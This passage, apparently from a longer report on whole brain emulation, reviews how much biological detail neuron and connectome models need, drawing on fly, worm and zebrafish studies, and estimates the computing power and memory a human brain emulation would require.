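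Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. In a later study described by PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, researchers trained networks of a fixed size on models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, and scored each cell's complexity by how badly the network predicted its output. Human cells generally scored higher. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* attributes this to human cells' larger, more branched dendrites and the steeper voltage dependence of their NMDA receptors.

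AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* presents the finding as a possible explanation for human cognitive abilities. That goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from 24 simulated cells and does not show whether people use the extra complexity. For brain emulation, the finding means that a simplification that works for rat neurons needs a separate test on human ones.

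### Evidence that simpler models can work

A cell may be capable of complex responses that its usual inputs rarely produce. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, tested this with a detailed model of a smaller pyramidal cell, from layer 2/3. They adjusted the activity of its more than 800 synapses until the voltages in its dendrites resembled recordings from living mice. They then tried to predict the soma's voltage with simpler models.

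A model that added up all the inputs and passed the total through one curve explained about 90% of the variation in the voltage. Dividing the dendrites into 23 parts, each with its own curve, raised this only to 91.5%. Splitting each input into a fast and a slow channel helped more than adding the 22 extra parts. NMDA receptors still had a large effect, but they mostly made excitatory inputs stronger and longer-lasting, which a simple model can include by changing the size and shape of each input.

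The unexplained 10% of the variance could still matter. If the voltage has a standard deviation of 3 mV, the error has a standard deviation of √0.1 × 3 ≈ 0.9 mV. That is close to the 1 mV of added noise at which runs of Nolte and colleagues' cortical model began to diverge faster. Unlike random noise, this error would be the same every time the inputs were the same. Ujfalussy and colleagues also switched off the cell's spikes for this test. The extra parts did improve predictions of large voltage rises, which are the most likely to make a cell fire.

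Their simulations also show that experiments with simple stimuli can mislead. Some versions of the cell responded very differently from one another to a short burst at neighbouring synapses but almost identically to realistic input, while others matched in the simple test but differed under realistic input. Observing a local spike in a tissue slice is therefore weak evidence that local spikes shape the cell's output in a living brain.

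Evidence from recordings in living animals is mixed. *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making* (Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues, 2019) measured calcium in the dendrites of mice that were making decisions based on touch. Most of the dendritic signals coincided with activity throughout the cell, so a point neuron might capture them. But signals related to the task differed between branches, and within a branch they clustered over about 10 micrometres. The microscope took only 15 images per second, too few to show which local events affected a particular spike.

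Modellers can also simplify a detailed neuron automatically. The method in *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models* (Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues, 2020) replaces each main dendrite and all its branches with one unbranched cylinder. It moves each synapse to the point on the cylinder from which it affects the soma as strongly as before. This reduced the layer 5 cell from 642 compartments to 50. Simulating 50 seconds of activity with 10,000 synapses then took 69 seconds of computing instead of 2,906. Computing time fell 42-fold, more than the 13-fold cut in compartments, because the method also merges synapses that land in the same place.

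In one test, the reduced cell fired 11.3 spikes per second and the original 11.8, and the timing of their spikes matched with a score of 0.8 out of 1. But when the cell had NMDA receptors, the match was poor at low firing rates and improved substantially only above about 7 spikes per second. This is a serious limitation, since many cortical cells fire more slowly than that. Ujfalussy and colleagues' cell, for instance, peaked at 1 to 2 spikes per second.

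In the worked example, if the four branches all grow from the same main dendrite and their synapses affect the soma equally, the method moves all four synapses to the same point. The reduced cell then no longer responds differently to clustered and spread-out inputs. *DendroTweaks, an interactive approach for unraveling dendritic dynamics* presents a more recent tool that allows intermediate levels of simplification, which keep some of the branching.

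Wybo and colleagues' method lets the modeller choose which points on the dendrites to keep. Their program then calculates the properties of a compartment at each point, so that the reduced cell responds to small test currents as the full cell does. The number of compartments needed depends on the behaviour the modeller wants to preserve.

| Compartments | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 (soma only) | The cell spikes, but slightly too late |
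| 3 (soma and two input sites) | The cell responds differently depending on which of two inputs comes first |
| 5 (soma and four nearby points) | The size and timing of spikes are closer to the original |
| 5 (layer 5 cell, with no compartments along its main trunk) | A calcium spike still occurs, but a simultaneous input to the soma and dendrite no longer causes a burst of spikes |
| 11 (layer 5 cell, with compartments along its trunk) | The cell detects when inputs to the soma and dendrite coincide, as the original does |

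The two five-compartment models show that where compartments are placed can matter as much as how many there are. For a small cell receiving realistic input, accuracy kept improving up to about three compartments per 100 micrometres of dendrite. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that a human layer 2/3 pyramidal cell has an average of 11.6 millimetres of dendrite in total, about twice as much as in rodents. At the same density, a human cell would need about 350 compartments. If every 10-micrometre cluster needed its own compartment, the cell would need nearly 1,200.

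More compartments do not guarantee a more accurate model, because researchers have to find the right parameter values for them. Wybo and colleagues note that detailed models can have tens of thousands of parameters, while researchers can record from only a few places on a dendrite. As a result, many different sets of values fit the recordings equally well. In a competition to predict the spikes of real neurons, an abstract model beat the detailed ones. A brain scan would only partly help researchers find the right values. Electron microscopy shows the shape of every branch but, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, very little about which ion channels the branches contain.

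All of these tests check a simplified cell's voltage or spikes while its synapses stay fixed. Local spikes also affect learning, because they raise the calcium level inside a branch, which can trigger lasting changes in its synapses, as *The dendritic engram* explains. If a local spike strengthened four neighbouring synapses without making the cell fire, a point neuron would correctly stay silent but would miss the change, and would respond wrongly the next time the inputs arrived. An emulation that has to learn may therefore need branches that an emulation with fixed synapses could omit.

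### Does a large imitation mean a complex neuron?

Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network has 896 units. *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' own centre, ELSC, states that about 600 to 900 artificial neurons are needed per biological neuron. In *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, St Jules (2021) suggested that anyone who ignores this result probably underestimates the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks.

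This inference is flawed because the network's size depends on its design as well as on the neuron. In the same study, a network imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest neuron model in common use. The neuron has 100 synaptic weights and a single voltage, which takes about 5 operations per millisecond to update. The network had no memory, so at every millisecond it had to process the previous 80 ms of input from all 100 synapses. That took 100 × 80 = 8,000 weights, so judging the neuron's size by the network's would overstate it by a factor of 80.

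Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a network with a memory. It stores several numbers that fade at different rates. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) gives the update for each stored number m as

m_new = k · m + (1 − k) · f(s, m), where k = exp(−Δt/τ)

Here s is the current input, τ is the time constant, and f is a small trained network whose output depends on all the stored numbers. This update has the same form as the exact update for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, except that f replaces the voltage towards which the cell would settle. The table shows how many parameters different designs needed to imitate the layer 5 cell with an accuracy score of at least 0.991.

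| Design | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Network without memory, as in the original study | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a general-purpose network with memory | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 |
| The same, with inputs grouped into branches | 8,000 |

A better design thus shrank the network needed to imitate the neuron more than 1,000-fold, though the neuron itself had not changed. Beniaguev and colleagues had warned that the size of their network set only an upper limit on the cell's complexity. Carlsmith is similarly cautious about estimates based on deep-network models of neurons in the retina. Some of these suggest that matching the brain takes more computing power than he thinks likely, but he treats them as weak evidence.

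The small version is still much more complex than a point neuron. Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions required 10 to 20 stored numbers and a strongly nonlinear way of combining inputs. The version with branches first adds up neighbouring inputs, which works only if the modeller knows which synapses are neighbours. Scrambling the synapses' positions made the predictions worse, as the four-input example would suggest.

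A second weakness is that the networks imitate a computer model rather than a living cell. If the model has the wrong ion channels, a perfect imitation has the same fault. The model's random inputs may also include many patterns that never occur in a brain, so part of the network's size may go towards responses an emulation doesn't need. But a network that predicts spikes well may also omit the local calcium signals involved in learning. The network's size is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for what an emulation needs.

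Imitations can still be useful as replacements for detailed neurons. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, a trained network reproduced the way NMDA receptors boost inputs that arrive close together. But training such a network first requires a detailed model. If each neuron in a brain needed its own 8,000 parameters, storing them would take nearly as much memory as storing 10,000 synaptic weights per neuron. Cells of the same type could perhaps share most of these parameters.

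Judging simplified neurons one at a time may also be a mistake. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields* uses artificial networks in which researchers can vary the complexity of the neurons without changing the number of connections. According to its full title, the value of matching a neuron's inputs to the layout of the senses depends on how complex the neurons are. If the same is true of brains, an exact copy of a connectome could work differently with simpler neurons.

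### What each kind of neuron costs

The table below roughly compares the computation each model requires. Its first two rows are Izhikevich's estimates for integrate-and-fire and Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons. The comparison assumes that each compartment takes as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, and that a network imitating a neuron performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter every millisecond.

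| Model of one neuron | Operations per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | 5 | 5,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron | 1,200 | 1.2 million |
| 5 compartments | 6,000 | 6 million |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron with branches | 16,000 | 16 million |
| 50 compartments (Amsalem and colleagues' reduced cell) | 60,000 | 60 million |
| 350 compartments (estimate for a human cell) | 420,000 | 420 million |
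| 642 compartments (the original layer 5 cell) | 770,000 | 770 million |
| Seven-layer network with 9.2 million parameters | 18 million | 18 billion |

The figures for compartments are probably too low for the most detailed cells, which have many more types of channel than the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Operation counts also don't reliably predict speed. Beniaguev and colleagues found that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation, even though the table lists more operations for the network. AI processors are built for the large multiplications such networks use, which may explain much of the difference.

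Simulating synapses takes additional computation. At one spike per second each, 10,000 synapses deliver 10 spikes per millisecond, which take at least 10 operations to process. That is twice as many as it takes to update an integrate-and-fire neuron, but negligible next to the number for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Tracking a separate current at each synapse would take more operations.

Many dendritic effects need only NMDA synapses, so a modeller can include branches with less computation by restricting the spike-generating channels to the soma and giving the other compartments a simple leak. Each of these compartments then takes little more computation than an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a five-compartment cell needs not much more than 1,200 operations per millisecond, plus those for its synapses. This simplification loses some accuracy, since Wybo and colleagues found that adding active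 channels to the dendrites improved the match between spikes by about 10%.

Carlsmith's figures are lower. The range he considers most plausible for matching the brain, divided by roughly 100 billion neurons, is 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron, including synapses. Simulating even a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron takes slightly more than the top of this range. Of the more than 30 experts he consulted, some were sympathetic to estimates in this range and others were more sceptical. He found the arguments for lower numbers stronger, but acknowledged that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low requirements.

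He also thinks it less than 10% likely that the brain's abilities require more than about 10 billion FLOP/s per neuron. The seven-layer network would exceed even that limit, while the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron is far below it. But his estimates are for matching a brain's abilities, which an engineer could do with simpler units connected differently. An emulation copies its connections from a particular person's brain, where they developed between cells with working dendrites, so its neurons may need more computation than his range allows.

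## What have models of real nervous systems shown about the detail needed?

A detailed simulation of one cell can show what its dendrites are able to do, but not how much a whole brain relies on them. To find out, researchers can model a small animal's nervous system, leave out some of the biology, and compare the model with the living animal. Models with simple neurons and the right wiring already reproduce some reflexes. Many of the models' failures come from information that a wiring map lacks, such as how strong a connection is, whether it excites or inhibits, and which chemical signals bypass the synapses.

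### A fly brain of identical point neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly with 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The model is similar to the one Wang and colleagues ran on Loihi 2 chips. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses in the connectome multiplied by 0.275 mV, and it is negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. All the neurons have the same threshold, time constants and other properties, taken from earlier experiments and models.

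The researchers tuned only the 0.275 mV value, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube.

In this model, input fades within a few milliseconds and the voltage responds more slowly, so a single spike at one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 mV. About 160 synapses must deliver spikes at the same moment to bring a resting cell to its threshold, 7 mV above rest. A few missing or false synapses in the map should therefore make little difference to most cells.

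Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. In the largest experiment, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting no movement every time would have been right about 87%. In the other experiments, 84% of the predictions were correct.

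Two of the correct predictions are more impressive than the percentages. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and the flies behaved that way. The model also predicted the effects of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Both connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses, but only the first group activates it strongly. Synapse counts alone would not have predicted this difference, which arises in the model because the second group also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

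The researchers also changed the model to see which details mattered.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights shuffled among the connections | Sugar neurons activated MN9 in 1 of 100 runs, instead of all of them |
| All weights 30% weaker | 85% of predictions correct, instead of 91% |
| All weights 30% stronger | 88% correct |
| Inhibition 50% weaker | 88% correct |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 89% correct |
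| Glutamate excites cells instead of inhibiting them | Bitter taste no longer suppresses feeding, and false alarms in the 106-type experiment rise from 1% to 16% |

The tests with weaker and stronger weights were easier to pass because the researchers adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Still, large errors in overall strength affected the model less than a wrong sign did. A sign takes only one bit to store, but glutamate is the predicted transmitter of about 24% of the fly's neurons, so getting its sign wrong reverses the modeled effect of all those neurons.

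The model failed mainly for inhibitory neurons and for neurons that use other chemical signals. Its neurons never fire without input, so inhibiting a cell that receives none has no effect. In a real fly, that cell might already be firing, and inhibiting it might release other cells from inhibition. The model also wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea was unnecessary for feeding. Blocking a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) impaired feeding as much as silencing Usnea did.

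Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Most of their tests checked whether a cell responds or matters to the behavior, not when it spikes. Identical point neurons are therefore good enough to trace the main pathways of a reflex, but an emulation has to meet a much higher standard.

### Fitting what the wiring leaves out

Detecting motion depends more on timing, because the brain has to compare what neighbouring parts of the eye saw a moment apart. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled the fly's motion-detecting system with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connections and their synapse counts came from the connectome, and their signs (excitatory or inhibitory) came from gene expression data.

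That left 734 unknown numbers: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. The researchers found values by training the model to detect motion in video clips. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, so they could test the model against such recordings.

They compared the model with results from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, experiments had shown whether the cell responds more to brightening or to darkening. The best-trained model's predictions were correct for 30 of them, and the median prediction of the ten best models was correct for all 32. The models also correctly identified the fly's T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, and correctly predicted that the cells feeding into them do not respond more strongly to one direction of motion than to others.

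Lappalainen and colleagues then withheld information to see which predictions would fail. Knowing the signs of the connections was enough to predict whether cells prefer brightening or darkening. Predicting which cells are sensitive to direction also required knowing which individual cells connect, and predicting the direction they prefer required the synapse counts as well. When the researchers treated all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another, the model did no better than one with random values for the unknown numbers.

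The neurons in this model don't spike, and nearly all have a single compartment. That suits the fly's visual system, where many cells are small and many don't spike. The exception is CT1, which spans the whole visual area and whose parts work almost independently, so the researchers gave it a separate compartment for each column of the eye. A model of human cortex, with its large branching cells, would probably need multiple compartments per cell much more often.

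### A fly brain in a virtual body

In early 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company described it as a complete brain emulation connected to a body. Eon's later account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes the fly as a combination of published models.

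The fly's brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, which receives input from Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system. Its body is a published physics model with 87 joints. When the body touches virtual sugar, the program activates the brain's taste neurons. It simulates the brain for 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body. These signals steer a separate controller that was trained to imitate how real flies walk. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

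Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 such neurons. The company calls the visual input "decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does, and says that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The lifelike leg movements therefore come from the controller and provide very little evidence about the brain model.

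A second virtual animal showed that realistic walking can be misleading. *The digital sphinx* describes a model of a worm's nervous system controlling a fly's body. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington placed a network between the two and trained it by trial and error to reproduce a fly's walk. The virtual animal walked realistically, even though worms have no legs.

In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, one of Lappalainen's co-authors, says that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon's was. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests testing this by replacing the connectome with random connections. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now heads engineering at Eon, agrees that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and prefers to call it a digital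 twin or an embodied model.

The criticism applies less to feeding than to walking. Shuffling the weights in the original brain model almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9, so the real wiring helps determine when the fly eats. Eon's account includes no such test for steering or for the complete fly. The company also says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

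The body matters too. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map of the fly's entire nervous system. The map shows that many local circuits share control of behaviour. A simulation that connects a brain to a general-purpose walking program leaves those circuits out.

### Why a complete map of the worm was not enough

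The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, but no model yet reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow progress largely to missing measurements. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began in 2011, had electrical recordings for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels and had to infer other values from related channels in other species.

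A 2024 worm model, BAAIWorm, represents each neuron in much more detail than the fly models do. It has 136 neurons, divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. Zhao and colleagues checked the models of five neurons against electrical recordings and based the others on cells with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in living worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076) on a scale from −1 to 1. In a simulated body, the model zigzags towards a chemical source as a real worm does.

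Because the developers fitted the synapses to the recordings, this match does not show that the synapses resemble the worm's own. Removing the neurons' branches or their connections disrupted the activity and impaired forward movement, but removing parts would damage almost any finished model. To find out whether the branches are necessary, someone would have to fit a version without them from the start and compare the two.

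Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the wiring map more directly. They used light to stimulate single neurons in 113 worms, one neuron every 30 seconds, while recording calcium levels in the other neurons of the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

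The responses matched the wiring only loosely. Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than distant ones, but many direct connections had no detectable effect. When the researchers simulated the same experiment in a model based on the connectome, it predicted response sizes less accurately than if it had given the average response every time. Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements helped, but the match was still poor.

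Part of the reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, which spread through the surrounding fluid and reach cells they have no synapse with. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot release these signals normally, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. They found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way. The neuron RID has few and weak synapses but strongly affected several cells that the wiring model predicted would not respond. The signals sometimes acted in less than a second.

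Later work by the same team suggests that the wiring still matters most. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a model that the team restricted to the worm's real connections and trained on part of the stimulation data. It predicted the rest of the responses well, even between neurons with no direct connection. It did poorly with scrambled connections. The wiring therefore contains much of the information a model needs, but researchers also need recordings of activity to find the strengths and time constants.

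The stimulation data are imperfect. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible also made them less active than normal. Responses varied between trials and between animals, which limits how well any single model can match the averages.

### Signals that a wiring map misses

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study that identified 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor in the worm. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines such pairings with data on which cells make each peptide and which carry its receptor, and finds a dense network with many long signalling chains. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* similarly maps dopamine, serotonin and related transmitters, which also act outside synapses. Both maps show which cells could communicate, but not how strongly the signals act in a living worm.

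Neuropeptides can even reverse the effect of a synapse. Randi and colleagues give the example of a neuron called AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate but in practice excites it, because AFD also releases neuropeptides. A modeller who considered only the glutamate would wrongly treat the connection as inhibitory.

Simulating neuropeptides should take little extra computation, since their concentrations change much more slowly than voltages and a program could update them less often. Measuring where each peptide goes and what it does is harder. It is also unclear how far the results from worms apply to people. Human brains contain neuropeptides too, but Randi and colleagues note that diffusion works best over short distances, so in a larger brain these signals may be slower or weaker.

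Many maps also leave out some or all gap junctions, which are channels that join two neurons directly. Current flows through them whenever the neurons' voltages differ, without a spike or a transmitter. The 1986 map of the worm listed about 600 gap junctions, but even recent maps often miss some. Shiu and colleagues could not identify any in the images of the fly's brain, so their model has none. Finding them reliably requires sharper images, which would make a scan of a human brain take longer and produce more data.

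Brains also contain glia, cells that support neurons and can influence their activity. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment by Mu, Bennett and colleagues, which found that glia in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the fish's actions are futile and then suppress those actions. A model that simulated neurons perfectly but left out glia would not reproduce this suppression. Nobody knows how many other behaviours depend on glia in this way.

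### Predicting activity in a whole fish brain

The zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can record most of its brain at once. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva and used the data to build *ZAPBench*, a public test of how well models predict neural activity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the recording lasted about two hours, during which the fish responded to nine kinds of visual scene. Developers train their models on part of the recording and test them on the rest, which includes one kind of scene absent from the training data.

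One model used the video of the fish's brain directly, without separating it into neurons. It predicted activity more accurately than models of individual neurons when both were given only a short stretch of past activity, but about equally well when they were given a longer one. Training it first on data from two other fish did not help. Predicting activity far ahead remains difficult with both approaches.

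These results don't yet show how much biological detail an emulation needs. A model can predict activity from statistical patterns alone, without simulating synapses or ion channels. The recording also captures only about one image per second, so a model could do well while getting the timing of every spike wrong. Lueckmann and colleagues say the same fish's wiring is being mapped down to single synapses. The benchmark should become more useful once that map is available, because researchers could then add one kind of detail at a time and see whether the predictions improve.

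A smaller zebrafish study has already combined wiring with recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this 2024 model, built by Vishwanathan and colleagues, which covers about 3,000 brainstem neurons, including a circuit that holds the eyes steady. The model's neurons only add up their inputs, and its 75,000 synapses come from a single fish. It correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position is distributed among neurons in 20 other fish. Simulating spikes or dendrites seems unnecessary for predicting such averages in a circuit that mainly adds up signals.

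### Harmless errors and harmful ones

Very different parameter values can produce similar behaviour, so it is hard to judge from behaviour whether a model's parameters are accurate. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their visual model with the same wiring. In some, a motion detector called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it preferred downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the first group, 5.316 for the second and 5.357 for the third. The first two differ by only 0.4%, so it would be hard to distinguish versions with the correct T4c preference from those with the opposite preference by performance alone.

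One recording makes it much easier to tell which models are right. When the researchers kept only the versions in which T4c preferred upward motion, two of the cells that feed into it, Mi4 and Mi9, also responded correctly. An emulation project could likewise choose a few neurons whose activity would rule out as many wrong models as possible.

Sparse wiring helps too, because each missing connection is one less strength to determine. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the responses of individual neurons with the originals. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the median correlation above 0.9 in every case, so even rough measurements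 of strength can be very valuable.

The effect of a measurement error also depends on the other errors. Suppose a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 7 mV above rest. A steady excitatory input alone would raise its voltage by 20 mV, and a steady inhibitory input would lower it by 12 mV. Together they drive the voltage toward 8 mV above rest, so it crosses the threshold and the cell fires.

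| Error in the model | Voltage the cell heads for | Threshold | Time between spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 mV | 7 mV | 42 ms |
| Both inputs 10% too strong | 8.8 mV | 7 mV | 32 ms |
| Both inputs 10% too strong and threshold 10% too high | 8.8 mV | 7.7 mV | 42 ms |
| Excitation 10% too strong, inhibition 10% too weak | 11.2 mV | 7 mV | 20 ms |
| Excitation 10% too weak, inhibition 10% too strong | 4.8 mV | 7 mV | Never fires |

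The average error across a model's parameters is a poor guide to whether the model will work, because three errors of 10% can cancel exactly, while two can silence the cell. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) reach the related conclusion that even the best data on connections leave many values open in spiking networks, so modellers must also use what they know about the brain's activity.

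Averaging measurements from several animals can add error even when every measurement is perfect. Suppose one animal's synapse adds 1 mV on 10% of spikes, and the same synapse in another animal adds 0.2 mV on 50% of spikes. Both add an average of 0.1 mV per spike. A modeller who averages the voltages and the percentages separately gets a synapse that adds 0.6 mV on 30% of spikes, or 0.18 mV on average, which is 80% too strong. To avoid this, researchers need to measure both properties together in the same animal, or at least learn how they vary together.

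*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analysed a simplified model of the fly's brain and found that the model's activity is best described by small, independent groups of neurons, so stimulating one group has little effect on the others. If real brains work this way, a badly measured circuit might impair one of an emulation's abilities and leave most others intact. The study notes that only further stimulation experiments can show how far signals really spread.

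### Measurement error in bits

An error in measuring synapses can be converted into bits by asking how coarsely a computer would have to round the true strengths to cause an error of the same size. Suppose strengths span a 60-fold range, like the spine volumes measured in rat hippocampus, and each stored value is larger than the last by a constant factor. If e is the typical relative error, the number of bits is approximately

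bits = log₂( ln(60) / (e · √12) )

The √12 is the same factor as in the earlier calculation for voltages.

| Typical error in each measured strength | Bits that would cause the same error |
|---|---|
| 3% | 5.3 |
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 30% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 |

A scan that measured each synapse to within about 30% would therefore be no more accurate than perfect measurements rounded to 2 bits. Rounding to BF16, the coarsest of the 16-bit formats described earlier, changes a number by at most 0.4%, so the measurement error would be about 75 times as large as the worst rounding error.

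The rat cortex measurements described earlier suggest a similar figure. In them, a synapse's contact area accounted for 73% to 86% of the variation in its number of receptors. If both quantities follow bell curves, the area provides ½ · log₂(1/(1 − 0.73)) ≈ 0.9 bits of information about the number of receptors at the lower percentage and 1.4 bits at the higher one. It would provide even less information about the synapse's electrical strength.

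How much these errors matter depends on whether synapses share them. Independent errors largely average out over a neuron's many inputs. If every input is 30% too strong, the errors don't average out, but one recording might be enough to correct them. Shiu and colleagues similarly set the strength of every synapse in the fly's brain with a single number. An error that affects one type of cell, as the wrong sign for glutamate did, is harder to deal with because it doesn't average out and rescaling the whole brain doesn't remove it.

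Independent errors do more damage to memories, which may depend on differences between individual synapses that can't be seen in a neuron's total input. Reducing measurement error from 30% to 10% would provide about 1.6 more bits of information per synapse.

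## How do precision and detail change the computer that is needed?

Storing an emulation's numbers in fewer bits can make the computer it needs several times smaller, but adding or removing biological detail can change the required size by a factor of a million. The savings from fewer bits are limited because much of the memory records which neurons connect to which, and a program can't round that information.

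### From 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power and memory needed to emulate a human brain at most of their levels of detail. To estimate computing power, they multiplied the number of parts at each level by the operations per part in each time step and the number of time steps per second.

| Level | What they counted | Operations per second | Memory |
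|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population | 10^13 connections between groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 TB |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^15 synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 TB |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 | 10,000 TB |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^16 compartments, 100 chemicals in each | 10^25 | 1 million TB |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^16 compartments, 1,000 chemicals in each, 100 states or places for each chemical | 10^30 | 1 billion TB |

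Two of the totals seem to contain mistakes. The factors listed for level 4 multiply to 10^19. The level 5 total should be 10^21, because the listed figure counts 1,000 operations per 0.1 ms step instead of per millisecond. Neither mistake matters much in a range this wide.

The memory figures for levels 5 to 9 are based on one byte (8 bits) per quantity. Using FP32 instead would raise the level 5 figure from 10,000 to 40,000 TB, but moving up to level 6 would raise it to 1,000,000 TB.

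### Two scenarios for a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed the range by choosing two kinds of model. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose current rises and fades smoothly. The more complex one has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen after use. Both assume FP16 arithmetic and 32 bits for each stored variable. Neither includes long-term learning, neuromodulation or glia, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly detailed model could need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

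*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, works through the complex scenario with figures from the report's data repository. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices that contain the calculations, so their assumptions need checking.

| Part of the model | Number | FLOP/s for each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | 3.0 × 10^17 |
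| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | 1.4 × 10^19 |

Synapses account for 98% of the total. Each needs only 8 operations per update, but the program updates it 10,000 times a second. The figure for neurons is plausible, since it is a little over half the earlier estimate for a five-compartment cell.

The total is far below Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5, mainly because the scenario has five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000. It is close to the estimate on the website of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which is about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 TB of memory for a human brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives the same totals for neurons modelled as simply as possible, and equates them to about 20,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI. Simple and complex neurons can lead to similar totals because synapses account for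 most of both.

### How much memory do the synapses take?

With 170 trillion synapses, each bit per synapse adds about 21 TB. The table shows how the total depends on the number of bits in each stored value. The last column assumes three values per synapse, such as weight, available transmitter and probability of release.

| Bits per value | Weights alone | Weights and 32-bit addresses | Three values and 32-bit addresses |
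|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 106 TB | 786 TB | 999 TB |
| 8 | 170 TB | 850 TB | 1,190 TB |
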